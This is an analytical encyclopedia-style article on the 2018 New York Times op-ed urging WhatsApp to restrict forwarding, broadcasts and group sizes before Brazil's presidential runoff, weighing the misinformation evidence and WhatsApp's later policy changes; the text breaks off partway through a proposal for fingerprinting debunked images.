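# The 2018 New York Times op-ed asking WhatsApp to limit sharing before Brazil's presidential runoff

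## WhatsApp in the 2018 election and the argument of the op-ed

"Fake News Is Poisoning Brazilian Politics. WhatsApp Can Stop It." appeared as an opinion article in The New York Times on 17 October 2018, eleven days before the runoff in Brazil's presidential election. Its authors were Cristina Tardáguila, who directed a fact-checking agency, the computer scientist Fabrício Benevenuto and the public-policy scholar Pablo Ortellado. They argued that misleading pictures were spreading widely on WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging app, and asked the company to make sending one message to many people harder until the vote was over. WhatsApp replied that there was not enough time to make the changes.

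### The election and the app

Brazil's presidential election goes to a runoff between the top two candidates if no one wins more than half of the valid votes in the first round. On 7 October 2018, Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right congressman from a small party, won 46.03% of the valid votes, according to *WhatsApp and political instability in Brazil* (Evangelista and Bruno, 2019). Fernando Haddad of the left-wing Workers' Party came second with 29%, according to RioOnWatch's *How WhatsApp Turned Brazil's 2018 Elections Upside-Down*. The two met in the runoff on 28 October.

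Haddad had entered the race late. His party's first choice, former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was serving a 12-year sentence for corruption, and in August the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs Brazilian elections, ruled that he could not stand. Pictures of him as a candidate kept circulating. *Disinformation and fake news spreads over WhatApp ahead of Brazil's presidential election* (Isaac and Roose, 2018) describes a popular WhatsApp image that paired Lula's name with the number 17. Brazilians vote by typing a number into a machine, and 17 belonged to Bolsonaro's party.

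Bolsonaro's lead surprised most analysts because he had almost no television time. Brazilian parties may not buy political advertisements on television; they receive free slots, and Bolsonaro's share was little more than 1%. Geraldo Alckmin, who had 44.3% of the airtime, finished fourth. Evangelista and Bruno hypothesized that Bolsonaro's campaign and some of his supporters made up for his lack of airtime on social media, and that WhatsApp groups played an important role. It is unclear how many votes this gained him. Bolsonaro won the runoff with 55%, and even Belli (2018), in *WhatsApp skewed Brazilian election, showing social media's danger to democracy*, argued that misinformation alone did not explain the result, since voters also wanted change after years of corruption scandals.

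About 120 million of Brazil's roughly 200 million people used WhatsApp. Isaac and Roose wrote that about 44% of voters used it to find political information. That matches Datafolha's *Intençao de voto presidente* (2018), a poll of 3,240 people on 2 October. Of the whole sample, 66.3% had a WhatsApp account, 44.0% read news about politics and the election there, and 24.3% shared it. Interviewers asked only whether people read such news on WhatsApp, so the 44% doesn't measure how much they read or whether they believed it.

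Facebook's figures in the same poll were similar, with 45.0% reading political news on it and 21.3% sharing it. WhatsApp was a special worry less because of the size of its audience than because it was hard to see what that audience received. Benevenuto and Melo (2024), in *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil*, point out that when a false story goes viral on an open social network, someone can at least find it and rebut it. On a messaging app, outsiders may never learn that it is going viral.

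Price helps explain why so many Brazilians relied on WhatsApp. Text messages had long been expensive in Brazil, and the media scholar David Nemer says in UVA Today's *What Brazilian Presidential Election Can Teach Us About Fake News* that one could cost around 55 times the North American price. Phone companies later sold plans that exempted WhatsApp from data charges, a practice called zero-rating. Evangelista and Bruno note that these were commonly the prepaid plans on which poorer Brazilians depend, and that customers who had run out of credit could still send and receive pictures on WhatsApp. Opening a newspaper's website to check whether a picture was accurate, however, cost money.

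### How a message travelled

A WhatsApp chat connects either two people or a group, which in 2018 could have up to 256 members. Most groups were private, and an administrator added each new member, typically a relative, friend or colleague. A group became public when somebody posted its invitation link on the open web, allowing anyone to join. De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, cite a survey in which 76% of Brazilian WhatsApp users belonged to groups and 58% took part in groups with people they did not know. They regard public groups as shortcuts, because a message posted among strangers can quickly reach distant parts of the network that it would otherwise reach only slowly, from friend to friend.

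One of the two functions that moved messages beyond their original chat was the broadcast list, which sends a message separately to as many as 256 contacts. Each recipient sees an ordinary personal message and cannot tell that others have received it. If every recipient then sent it to 256 contacts of their own, and nobody appeared on two lists, the second round would reach 65,536 people. This is an upper limit, because real lists overlap and most people do not pass on everything they get. A broadcast also reaches only recipients who have saved the sender's number, according to WhatsApp's *How to use broadcast lists*, a later help page.

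The other function was forwarding, which let a user send a message they had received to several chats at once. In July 2018, WhatsApp lowered the maximum number of chats from 256 to 20 worldwide, a spokesperson told Poynter (2018), a US journalism institute. In India, the company lowered it to five.

This limit applies to the number of chats a user can forward a message to in a single action, which WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) gives as "5 chats at once". The user can then select the same message again and send it to more chats, and every recipient can do the same, so the total number of times a message can be forwarded is unlimited. Many descriptions get this wrong, and the error matters for the op-ed. Tardáguila and her co-authors wrote of restrictions on the number of times a message could be forwarded. DW's *WhatsApp restricts message forwarding* (2019) has the same wording,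 as does the headline of Nation's *Why you can't forward a WhatsApp message more than five times*, although the article itself explains the mechanism correctly.

The forwarding limit applies to the number of chats, and a chat can be a group. In October 2018, someone who belonged to 20 full groups could send a picture to 5,100 other people with one forward, assuming nobody else was in more than one of the groups.

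All of this traffic was end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and recipients could read a message. WhatsApp therefore could not search Brazilian chats for false claims as Facebook could search public posts. Benevenuto and Melo add that a forwarded message does not show who created it. A voter who received a picture from an aunt might have no way of knowing whether it originally came from a neighbour or a campaign.

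### The authors and their appeal

Tardáguila's organisation, Agência Lupa, had been trying to work around the encryption for months. It asked readers to send in suspicious WhatsApp messages, checked them and sent the verdicts back for readers to share. Lupa could see what some people were receiving this way, but not how far any of it had spread.

Benevenuto, an associate professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, could supply part of the missing information. He had founded "Eleições Sem Fake" ("Elections Without Fake News"), a project whose team joined public WhatsApp groups about politics, downloaded what members posted each day and counted how many groups each picture appeared in. Journalists consulted the counts on an online dashboard. The project had no access to private chats. Ortellado, the third author, ran GPOPAI at the University of São Paulo. New America's *How False News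 Haunted the Brazilian Elections* describes GPOPAI as a group that studies public policies for access to information.

Tardáguila told Poynter (2018) how the op-ed came about on the day it was published. She had spent weeks asking WhatsApp what it was doing about misinformation before the election, and the company would not comment. So the three authors went to The New York Times, which she called "the biggest megaphone in the world", hoping WhatsApp would have to respond. They had also put their proposals to the company that week, and it replied that there was not enough time to make the changes.

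Fact-checkers had reason to doubt that their work was enough, which may explain why one of them asked for changes to WhatsApp's sharing features. Leonardo Cazes, an editor on a verification project at the newspaper O Globo, told Isaac and Roose that readers often "just don't trust the debunk". Benevenuto and Melo later wrote that most of the messages in the groups they monitored had already been debunked by the time members shared them.

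The op-ed made three requests, all of them to lapse after the runoff on 28 October:

1. WhatsApp should lower the forward limit in Brazil from 20 chats to five, as it had in India.
2. It should reduce the number of contacts, then 256, to whom a user could broadcast a message.
3. It should hold new groups to fewer than 256 members.

Tardáguila told Poynter that the plan was "just until the 28th of October". Benevenuto compared it to containing a pandemic and to "putting Brazil in quarantine".

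### The argument in four steps

The case for these requests rests on the claim that misleading images were common among the pictures Brazilians shared most. Lupa had checked the 50 images that appeared most often in the public groups Benevenuto's team was monitoring, and it rated eight of them false and another 16 real but out of context. This doesn't establish what share of all WhatsApp traffic was misleading, but the most shared images were the relevant ones to check because limits on mass sharing affect them most.

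The authors also argue that WhatsApp's sharing features carried this material from the people who organised its distribution to ordinary users. Benevenuto and Melo describe the sequence in more detail than the op-ed does. In their account, producers make an image and broadcast it to regional and local activists, who post it in public groups. Members of those groups then pass it on until it reaches the private chats of people who never joined a political group. There is evidence for the middle of this chain. Evangelista and Bruno report that AM4, a company that worked openly for Bolsonaro's campaign, supplied content to 1,500 WhatsApp groups every day, and Benevenuto's own system showed the same pictures appearing in many groups.

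The start and end of this route are much less certain, because forwarding strips away a message's origin and encryption hides the private chats. Benevenuto and Melo therefore call their account of the route a reasonable speculation. Not everyone who passed on a false picture belonged to a campaign, and Lupa found misleading images coming from supporters of both the left and the right. On 18 October, a day after the op-ed, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported that companies were planning to spend millions of dollars in the week before the runoff on bulk political messages sent by specialist firms. The report strengthened the suspicion of organised distribution. It also raised a difficulty for the op-ed, whose proposals dealt with features available to every user and not with firms that might use special software and bought lists of phone numbers.

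Given this route, the authors predicted that misleading images would spread more slowly if each user could reach fewer people at a time. A quarantine works similarly: it cures nobody, but it reduces the number of people each carrier can infect. An activist limited to five chats could still send a picture to 20 by repeating the action four times, but some people further down the line would not bother. Because the date of the vote was fixed, the limits only had to delay a false picture for a few days, not stop it altogether. A rumour that would have reached a voter on 27 October does no harm to the election if it arrives on the 29th.

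Finally, they argued that WhatsApp could impose the limits within days without harming free speech or privacy. A cap on recipients does not depend on what a message contains, so Brazilians could still have written whatever they liked. WhatsApp would not have had to weaken its encryption or judge whether a picture was true, and the cap would have applied equally to Bolsonaro's supporters and Haddad's. Luiz Fux, a judge who had presided over the TSE, went much further, arguing that it might be sensible to curb free speech to protect the election. The op-ed's proposal was milder, but it would have slowed a parish notice or a correction from Lupa as much as a hoax. On speed, the authors could point to India, where the five-chat limit was already in place. WhatsApp contradicted this part of the argument, replying that there was not enough time.

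## The evidence that false images were widespread

The op-ed's figures on misleading images come from a single joint study by Benevenuto's team, Ortellado's group and Agência Lupa. According to the full text of the op-ed, reprinted in The Daily Tribune as *WhatsApp can stop fake news poisoning Brazilian politics*, they followed 347 public WhatsApp groups about Brazilian politics from 16 August, when the official campaign began, to the first round on 7 October.

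*(Mis)Information Dissemination in WhatsApp* (Resende, Melo and colleagues, 2019), a conference paper that Benevenuto co-wrote, describes how the team found the groups. They searched Google, Twitter and Facebook for the web address that all WhatsApp invitations share, together with the name of a politician or party, or a word associated with political extremism. They found 3,444 links, of which 1,828 still worked. Joining a group requires a phone, and the memory of the team's phones, of which Poynter reported there were five, limited how many groups they could follow. The paper covers 364 groups, slightly more than the op-ed reported for the same dates, with 18,725 users and 110,954 posted images.

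Lupa then rated the 50 images that members had shared most widely.

| Lupa's verdict | Images | Share of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| False | 8 | 16% |
| Real picture, but out of context or tied to distorted data | 16 | 32% |
| Unsubstantiated claim | 4 | 8% |
| Misleading in total | 28 | 56% |
| Fully true | 4 | 8% |
| Not accounted for in the op-ed | 18 | 36% |

It isn't clear how Lupa rated the other 18 images. Poynter wrote only that the images outside the main categories were "somewhere in the middle". Some were probably opinions, which fact-checkers do not rate. When Resende and colleagues had Lupa check 61 of the most shared images from the same campaign, Lupa set 14 aside for this reason. Of the remaining 47, it classed 17 as misinformation, 25 as misleading or inconclusive and five as true. The dates and the most popular picture were the same as in the op-ed's check, so this was probably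 an extended version of it and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The share of false images depends heavily on the denominator. The 42 images that failed the longer check are 69% of all 61, but 89% of the 47 that made a factual claim. *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020) incorrectly cites the op-ed as finding that 88% of the most popular images were fake or misleading, even though Benevenuto co-wrote the paper. *Desinformação em Plataformas Digitais* (2023), a Brazilian academic text, repeats the number. The op-ed's figure was 56%. The 88% may also come from a different denominator, since dividing the 28 misleading images by the 32 for which the op-ed gives a verdict yields 87.5%.

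### What the pictures showed

The most widely shared image was a black-and-white photograph of Fidel Castro with a young woman. The caption identified her as Dilma Rousseff, the former president from Haddad's party, and called her a "socialist student" of Castro's, but the photograph dates from April 1959, when Rousseff was 11. Another popular image, a montage, put Lula beside the man who had stabbed Bolsonaro at a rally on 6 September. In a student thesis, *O uso de fake news e seu impacto nas eleições presidenciais*, Portela (2019) notes that Magno Malta, a senator who supported Bolsonaro, shared a montage of this kind.

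Haddad's supporters more often used exaggerated figures to distort Bolsonaro's positions on taxes and the minimum wage. Some also shared a picture of Bolsonaro smiling as he walked into a hospital, claiming it proved he had staged the stabbing. He had visited the hospital earlier that day, before the attack.

The op-ed concluded that the problem "transcends ideological divides". Both sides did spread misinformation, but probably not equally. Congresso em Foco (2018), a Brazilian political news site, reported that 104 of the 123 falsehoods fact-checkers found during the election favoured Bolsonaro. This count depends on what the fact-checkers chose to examine, and it wasn't limited to WhatsApp. The op-ed doesn't break down its 28 misleading images by candidate.

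Real pictures used misleadingly outnumbered outright false ones by two to one. Comprova, a project in which 24 newsrooms checked rumours together, found a similar pattern in the WhatsApp messages that readers sent it. First Draft's *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil* reports that many of these messages were images, usually real ones with partisan captions.

In July 2026 Lupa published a report on electoral falsehoods between 2016 and 2026, which found that politicians had moved from inventing facts towards omission, exaggeration and selective quotation. O Popular's *Só um terço das falas de políticos checadas se mostram verdadeiras* reports that only 34% of the politicians' statements Lupa had checked over five election cycles were fully true. César (2026), in *60% das falas de políticos checadas mostram algum grau de distorção*, puts the share with some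 distortion at 60%. These figures cover politicians' statements, so they can't show whether WhatsApp pictures have become more or less accurate since 2018. Caniato (2026), in *Como o WhatsApp se tornou a linha central de transmissão*, reports Lupa's view that WhatsApp still helps rumours from other networks go viral and remains harder to trace. Outright fabrication has also continued. Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Lupa counted 554 deepfakes among 920 election posts made with AI.

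### From 50 images to the rest of WhatsApp

The finding that 56% of images were misleading applies only to the 50 most shared. Press reports that half of 100,000 images were misleading are wrong, because nobody checked all 100,000. Latin America Bureau correctly reported that 28 of the 50 were misleading.

The top 50 images were also very unusual. Resende and colleagues found that members shared the average picture once and the most popular one 125 times. Even if all 50 had reached 125 shares, they would have made up 6,250 of the 110,954 image posts, or less than 6%. Lupa never looked at most of what members saw in these groups.

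In the same paper, the team tried to measure misinformation across the whole collection by running every image through Google's image search and looking for matches on the websites of Brazilian fact-checkers. They found 70 false images this way. Adding the 17 from Lupa's list brought the total to 85, since two were on both lists. Members had posted these images 1,168 times, about 1% of all image posts, but the images appeared in 157 groups, or 44% of those monitored. Those groups averaged roughly seven such posts each over 53 days, or about one a week.

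The figure of one false image a week, which sounds much less alarming than 56%, counts only the false pictures on Lupa's list and those that the Google search matched to a fact-checker's website. The researchers expected to have caught most of the false images, especially the influential ones, but the small overlap between their two lists suggests that they didn't. The automatic search found only two of the 17 false images on Lupa's list, although these 17 were among the most shared pictures in the collection. The true share was probably well above 1%, but there is no good basis for saying how far above.

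A random sample would have better measured how widespread false images were. In India, Reis and colleagues had three journalists rate 500 randomly chosen images and 2,000 of the most shared, but they did no such rating for Brazil. Their Brazilian collection ran until November and covered over 400 groups. It contains 135 debunked images that members posted 2,209 times, and the researchers say they cannot claim the collection is statistically representative.

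Public groups may also differ from private ones. Resende and colleagues concede that they could not tell how representative their groups were, since nobody outside WhatsApp knew even the total number of groups in Brazil. People who join strangers to talk about politics are probably more partisan than most users, and including extremist terms in the search may have skewed the sample further. Benevenuto told Poynter that false content moved easily between public groups and from there trickled down into private chats. If he was right, the public groups gave a useful early view of what private users would receive. But a family chat also contains birthday greetings and photographs of children, so false content could make up a very different share of its messages.

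The little evidence on private groups comes from surveys. In April 2018, Ortellado and Márcio Ribeiro surveyed Brazilians about rumours concerning Marielle Franco, a Rio de Janeiro councillor whom gunmen had murdered the month before. Of 916 respondents who had received one defamatory text, 51% had seen it in a family group, according to IHU (2018), the website of a Brazilian university institute. Ortellado warned that this might be because people belong to more family groups than other kinds. The survey covered a single rumour months before the campaign, so it does not support the claim for which Resende and colleagues cite it, that family groups were responsible for 51% of the spread of fake news during the presidential election. It does establish that political falsehoods reached private family groups, as the op-ed's argument requires.

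### The pyramid and the network

Second, the op-ed argues that the images travelled from producers through activists to ordinary users, in what it calls a "combined pyramid and network strategy." The producers and activists form the pyramid, and the groups and chats in which users pass the images on form the network.

The data are fairly good evidence that the groups formed a network. Resende and colleagues counted two groups as linked if the same person had posted images in both. Of 333 groups, 206 were connected to one another, directly or through other groups, and the average distance between groups was about three and a half links. A picture could therefore cross much of the sample through people who belonged to several groups, without anyone directing it.

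The evidence for the pyramid is weaker. The researchers noted which group had each false image first and which groups had it later, and a few groups tended to be early, as one would expect if activists were seeding material in chosen places. But the group that was first most often also had the most users and images, so any picture was likely to appear there early. The order of appearance also does not prove that images passed from one group to another. Two people in different groups could have copied the same picture from Twitter, and 45% of the false images had appeared on the web before they reached the monitored groups.

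About a third of the false images appeared in the WhatsApp groups before Google found them anywhere else, compared with 3% of the unchecked images. The false images were also reposted faster, with 60% of repeat posts coming within 100 minutes of the previous one, compared with 40% for unchecked images. This could be the work of coordinated activists or of excited supporters.

A separate team at the State University of Rio de Janeiro monitored 90 WhatsApp groups for five months and closely tracked a hoax claiming that voting machines had annulled 7.2 million votes and so denied Bolsonaro victory in the first round. IHU (2018) reported that the hoax appeared 202 times in 41 groups, 37 of which were pro-Bolsonaro, right-wing or pro-military. The researchers thought Bolsonaro's supporters were better organised at spreading false news, but this is hard to judge without knowing how many of the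 90 groups supported him. Aldé, a researcher quoted by Brasil de Fato, described two levels of circulation, with some people cynically spreading what they knew to be false and others sharing it because they believed it.

This is close to the op-ed's account, and so much repetition suggests a deliberate effort. Still, researchers watching a public group cannot see broadcast lists or tell what a sender knew about a message. Tardáguila and her co-authors admitted that they could not establish how far the campaigns were tied to parties or candidates.

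### Whether exposure changed beliefs or votes

The 2018 study measured what people posted but not what they believed. The best evidence on belief comes from the next presidential election. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users before the 2022 vote. They randomly assigned some to switch off automatic downloads of pictures, videos and audio for three weeks, told them not to open such files by hand, and monitored whether they complied. All participants answered a survey a few days after the election.

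People who had switched off downloads recalled fewer of the false rumours that had circulated, by 0.38 standard deviations. If recall follows a bell curve, about 65% of the comparison group remembered more of these rumours than the average person who had switched off downloads. Those who had switched off downloads also recalled fewer true headlines, though the drop was smaller. But they were no better at judging whether the rumours were true, and no less polarised.

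The average combines opposite effects in two groups. Participants who had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at spotting false rumours once the pictures stopped, while those who had rarely received any became worse. This is mildly encouraging for the op-ed's proposal, because the frequent recipients were the most exposed to the material the limits were meant to slow down.

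The experiment doesn't directly show what limits on sharing would have done in 2018. It hid nearly all media from participants, whereas the limits would have stopped only some pictures. But participants' friends and relatives still received everything and could repeat rumours to them in person, while nationwide limits would have reduced what those friends and relatives saw too. The published summary reports no effect on vote choice, so the experiment doesn't help answer that question.

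Other evidence that WhatsApp influenced votes is weak. Portela cites Datafolha figures showing that 61% of Bolsonaro's voters got political information from WhatsApp, compared with 38% of Haddad's. But social media users were younger, richer and better educated than other voters, so the gap may be due more to the kind of people who used WhatsApp than to what they read there.

Messages from friends may carry particular weight. In the same poll, 59% of voters called conversations with family, friends or colleagues very important to their choice, compared with 43% for television news. Deutsche Welle's *Por que Whatsapp virou arma poderosa na campanha eleitoral* (2026) similarly attributes WhatsApp's political influence to messages from acquaintances counting for more than official advertising.

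Portela also interviewed a 42-year-old manicurist who said that a false story had helped persuade her to vote for Bolsonaro. The story was that Haddad had created a "gay kit" for public schools when he was education minister. She had received the story on WhatsApp many times, and everyone at her church had been talking about it too. Her children, who attended a public school, told her there was nothing of the kind there, but she was frightened anyway.

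## The three proposed limits and what they could do

The op-ed gave a number for only one of its three limits, asking WhatsApp to lower the forward limit from 20 chats to five. The passage reprinted in Nieman Lab's *What to know about WhatsApp in Brazil ahead of Sunday’s election* (2018) gives no new maximum for broadcast lists or new groups, and it exempts groups that already existed. The requests make more sense together because someone who reaches the forward limit can send the same picture through a broadcast list, and someone whose lists shrink can add people to a new group.

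### Forwarding to five chats instead of 20

A lower forward limit slows a message because the reduction compounds with each round of forwarding. Suppose someone forwards a picture to as many full groups of 256 as the limit allows. One member of each group then does the same, once, and no group receives the picture twice. The table shows the number of group memberships newly reached in each round, so someone who belongs to two of the groups counts twice.

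| Round | Limit of 20 | Limit of five | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 1,280 | 4 times |
| 2 | 102,400 | 6,400 | 16 times |
| 3 | 2,048,000 | 32,000 | 64 times |

This gap would be smaller in practice, because people can forward a picture more than once. If everybody forwarded it four times, the lower limit would have no effect. If everybody forwarded it twice, reaching ten groups each, the third round would reach 256,000 memberships, an eightfold reduction instead of a 64-fold one.

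Some messages urged people to make the effort to share them. First Draft reports that the text readers most often sent to the fact-checking project Comprova was about supposed fraud in the first round. It asked people to "send this message to just 20 contacts in a minute", and 20 was the forward limit at the time. With a lower limit, people could still have copied the text and pasted it into as many chats as they liked.

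The example also assumes that every forward reaches a new group, which at a limit of 20 means 8,000 new groups in the third round. Since real groups share members, a fast-spreading picture soon reaches people who have already seen it, while a slower one is still reaching new people. The gap between them therefore shrinks over time. The gap also starts smaller if few people want to forward a picture to more than five chats.

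The number of people who forward a picture matters as much as the limit. If four members of each group forward it to five groups each, it spreads from group to group as fast as it would with one member and a limit of 20. With a limit of five, its spread keeps growing as long as more than one group in five contains somebody who forwards it to five others. An alarming picture could easily exceed that threshold, though a dull one may well fall short.

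### A simulation of the limits

About a year after the op-ed, de Freitas Melo and others on Benevenuto's team tested the forward limit in a simulation built from 414 Brazilian political groups with 17,465 users. They did the same for groups in India and Indonesia. They used a susceptible-exposed-infected model from epidemiology. A user is susceptible until the message appears in one of their groups, exposed after that, and infected when they pass it on.

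The simulation starts with one random user, who can send the message to at most five, 20 or 256 groups. Every member of those groups is exposed to the message and has some probability of sharing it. The process repeats until the spread stops or every user has shared the message.

Limits on forwarding and broadcasting slowed the spread about tenfold across sharing probabilities from 0.1% to 100%. According to the paper's conclusion, the delay was up to a hundredfold compared with a limit of 256. Neither figure isolates the effect of cutting the limit from 20 to five, which is only part of the drop from 256. Highly viral messages still crossed the whole network quickly at a limit of five.

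This last result weakens the op-ed's case less than it seems to. The team simulated only the largest set of connected groups, which contained 65.2% of the Brazilian groups. In the basic model nobody loses interest, so a message that people keep sharing will eventually reach everyone in that set, whatever the limit. The model can therefore estimate how long a limit delays a message, but it is poorly suited to testing whether a limit would make the message die out.

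The researchers added an expiry time in a later run. Messages that circulated for 100 rounds reached more than half of the users, and those that lasted 150 rounds reached almost everyone. But they ran this version only with a limit of five, so the results don't show whether a rumour that died out at that limit would have survived at 20. That comparison would have been the most useful one for the op-ed, because 80% of the real images in the groups lasted no more than two days. If a picture spreads more slowly, people may lose interest in it before it has gone far.

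Another run measured time in minutes instead of rounds, using the delays between real posts. Under the faster of two ways of estimating those delays, the message infected around half of the users in Brazil in about two days, even with a limit of five. Taken literally, this means the op-ed's forward limit couldn't have held back such a message for the 11 days before the runoff. However, the run gave exposed users a 10% chance of sharing, which comes to about 25 people in a full group. It also implies that thousands of users post the same message, whereas the most popular picture in the team's study of the 2018 campaign was shared 125 times. The simulated message was far more contagious than the pictures Lupa checked, which would probably have been easier to slow down.

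Benevenuto was lukewarm about the limit by then. He told Poynter (2019) that such restrictions "can have some effect", but that he had not expected the public groups to be so closely connected. Poynter reports that after the education minister claimed in 2019 that universities were full of debauchery, the circulation of old and out-of-context pictures of nude students rose by 950% within 24 hours. The limit of five was already in force, and it is not known how large the rise would have been with a limit of 20.

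### What the forward limit did in practice

WhatsApp granted the first request on 21 January 2019, 85 days after the runoff. It went further than the op-ed had asked by applying the limit of five to all users worldwide, with no end date. WhatsApp said a six-month trial had "significantly reduced forwarded messages around the world". Ortellado called the change a "move in the right direction" (Owen, 2019) and repeated the requests for smaller broadcasts and groups.

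WhatsApp said in an April 2020 post that forwarding had fallen 25% worldwide after its earlier limits. This is a modest drop, given that the maximum had gone from 256 chats to five. Most people had presumably never forwarded anything to more than five chats at once, so the limit mainly affected a minority of heavy sharers. These users were also the op-ed's main concern, but WhatsApp didn't report how much of the lost traffic was misleading.

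The same post announced a stricter rule, prompted by a surge in forwarding during the coronavirus pandemic. Once a message has gone through a chain of at least five forwards, users can forward it to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp can apply this rule without reading the message, because each message carries a hidden counter that goes up with each forward. According to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, the counter does not record who created or sent the message.

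Under this rule, if one member of each group in the worked example forwards a picture to one other group, the number of new groups stays the same each round instead of growing fivefold. Two weeks after introducing the rule, WhatsApp reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

Few messages reach this stage. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) describes a tool through which users in India and Brazil donated their messages to researchers, and only about 1% of the content was marked "frequently forwarded". The rule might still affect a good deal of harmful material. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, reconstructed the paths of messages in about 6,000 Indian groups and found that misinformation, hate speech and propaganda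 tended to travel further and more widely than normal messages. If the same is true in Brazil, a limit that applies regardless of content would still restrict harmful messages more than normal ones.

But WhatsApp counts forwards of a message, not of the picture in it, so a user who saves a picture and uploads it again starts from zero. Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, studied roughly 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups and concluded that users could easily get around the restrictions. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times", 59% lacked the mark. Some of these may have been early copies forwarded fewer than five times, so the 59% doesn't measure deliberate evasion. Still, WhatsApp's 70% figure may overstate the fall in viral content, since it would miss anything that people re-uploaded.

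Organised groups have the most reason to take this extra step, or not to use forwarding at all. *From fake news to real protests* analysed 13 million messages from Brazilian political groups and found that members had sent 58.9% of coordinated messages directly instead of forwarding them, according to a summary of the paper. The forward limit therefore seems better at slowing casual sharing by ordinary users, in the lower part of the op-ed's pyramid, than at restraining the activists near the top.

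### Smaller broadcast lists

The second request was aimed at those activists. If WhatsApp had cut the maximum broadcast list from 256 contacts to 128, two rounds of broadcasting would have reached at most 16,384 people instead of 65,536. But WhatsApp lets users create as many lists as they like, so an organiser could have split 256 contacts between two lists and sent the picture twice. The lower limit would have made broadcasting more tedious without capping the number of people one account could reach.

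Limiting how often people can broadcast would be harder to evade. In a later campaign, *WhatsApp reform features now to protect election integrity*, the technology nonprofit Mozilla proposed limiting lists to 50 people and each account to two broadcasts a day, from a month before an election until a month after it. Each account could then broadcast to at most 100 contacts a day. The op-ed's second request was similar but gave no numbers.

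WhatsApp did not shorten its broadcast lists. The maximum was still 256 contacts in June 2026, according to Blueticks (2026), a vendor of WhatsApp tools. The company has instead tried to limit how often users can send broadcasts. In March 2025 it announced a test of a monthly cap, according to *WhatsApp to Restrict Broadcast Message Limits, Including for Business Users* (Dhanya, 2025). Meta, its parent company, gave 30 messages as an example. Thirty broadcasts to a full list would still deliver 7,680 messages a month. WhatsApp's help page mentions the cap only for "some countries" and doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether Brazil is included.

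A limit that WhatsApp later planned to test may do more against unsolicited political messages. *WhatsApp will curb the number of messages people and businesses can send* describes a monthly limit that counts every message the recipient does not answer. Most messages to strangers on a bought list of phone numbers would count, because strangers, unlike friends, usually don't reply. WhatsApp had not decided how high the limit would be when it announced the test.

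When Meta announced the broadcast cap, it suggested that people with large audiences use Status updates, which are posts to a user's contacts, or channels. Channels, which WhatsApp introduced in 2023, let one account post to an unlimited number of followers. People have to choose to follow a channel, so it is a poor way to reach somebody who never asked for political news, but followers can forward its posts. Businesses have a separate allowance, which Meta's *Messaging Limits* defines as the number of different people they can message in 24 hours outside customer-service conversations. Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits* uses 100,000 as an example.

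### Smaller new groups

Campaigns could build an audience in 2018 by creating groups and adding people without asking them. Nieman Lab recounts a BBC interview with a woman in São Paulo who found herself in four groups, some run by administrators with foreign phone numbers. She left and reported them all, and a day or two later somebody added her to eight more. If new groups had been limited to 64 members, for example, an organiser would have needed four groups to hold as many people as one full group of 256, and would have had to post in each. Together with a forward limit of five, the smaller size would have cut the reach of a single forward from 1,280 memberships to 320.

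The weakness of this request is that it exempted existing groups. When the op-ed appeared, the campaign was two months old and the political groups were already active. Nemer had spent four months in four pro-Bolsonaro groups and received an average of 1,000 messages a day from each. A cap on new groups would not have affected these, so it could only have limited the network's growth in the last 11 days of the campaign.

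De Freitas Melo and colleagues compared WhatsApp with the discussion site Reddit, where a single group can have around 100,000 members. They concluded that WhatsApp's limit of 256 members per group prevented such giant hubs from forming. The limit did not prevent a message from reaching a large part of the network. They did not simulate smaller groups.

WhatsApp has since raised its group size limit instead of lowering it. The maximum went from 256 to 512 members in May 2022, according to MacRumors' *WhatsApp Rolls Out Message Reactions, Bigger File Size Limit* (2022), and to 1,024 that November, according to Meta's *Sharing Our Vision for Communities on WhatsApp* (2022).

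The larger group size may have undone much of what the lower forward limit achieved. Five groups of 1,024 have 5,120 memberships, the same number as 20 groups of 256. If the number of people who forward a picture grows with the group, from one member to four, the second and third rounds of the worked example also match the old limit of 20. Many groups are far from full, and the one-chat rule now slows a picture in later rounds, so sharing isn't as easy as it was in 2018. But in the first few rounds, a picture posted in large political groups could spread about as fast as it did then.

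In November 2022 WhatsApp also began the worldwide launch of Communities, a feature that brings several groups together and lets administrators send announcements to all their members. With it came a new restriction: when users forward a message that somebody has already forwarded, they can send it to only one group at a time, instead of five, according to Innovation Village, a technology news site. Communities reached Brazil in January 2023, because WhatsApp had promised not to launch it there before the 2022 presidential election. The op-ed had asked for similar restraint around a vote, but it wanted WhatsApp to limit features that people already used, which is harder than postponing a new one.

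In *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil*, Benevenuto and Melo later wrote that some of WhatsApp's restrictions turned out to be "just for the sake of appearances", since the company went on to add features that help content go viral. This criticism is fair for groups, where WhatsApp did the opposite of what Benevenuto and his co-authors requested in the op-ed, but too harsh for forwarding, where the rules are now stricter than the ones they requested.

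### Slowing only suspect messages

De Freitas Melo and colleagues ended their paper with a narrower proposal than the op-ed's. They suggested that WhatsApp could temporarily quarantine suspect users and content to limit the spread of messages, especially during elections. WhatsApp might have time to act, they suggested, for instance by disabling forwarding for a message that many users had seen but not yet shared.

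This requires a way to recognise a suspect message despite the encryption. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, proposed one for images that fact-checkers have already debunked:

1. WhatsApp turns each debunked image into a digital fingerprint, a short code that stays nearly the same if somebody crops the picture slightly or adds a little text.
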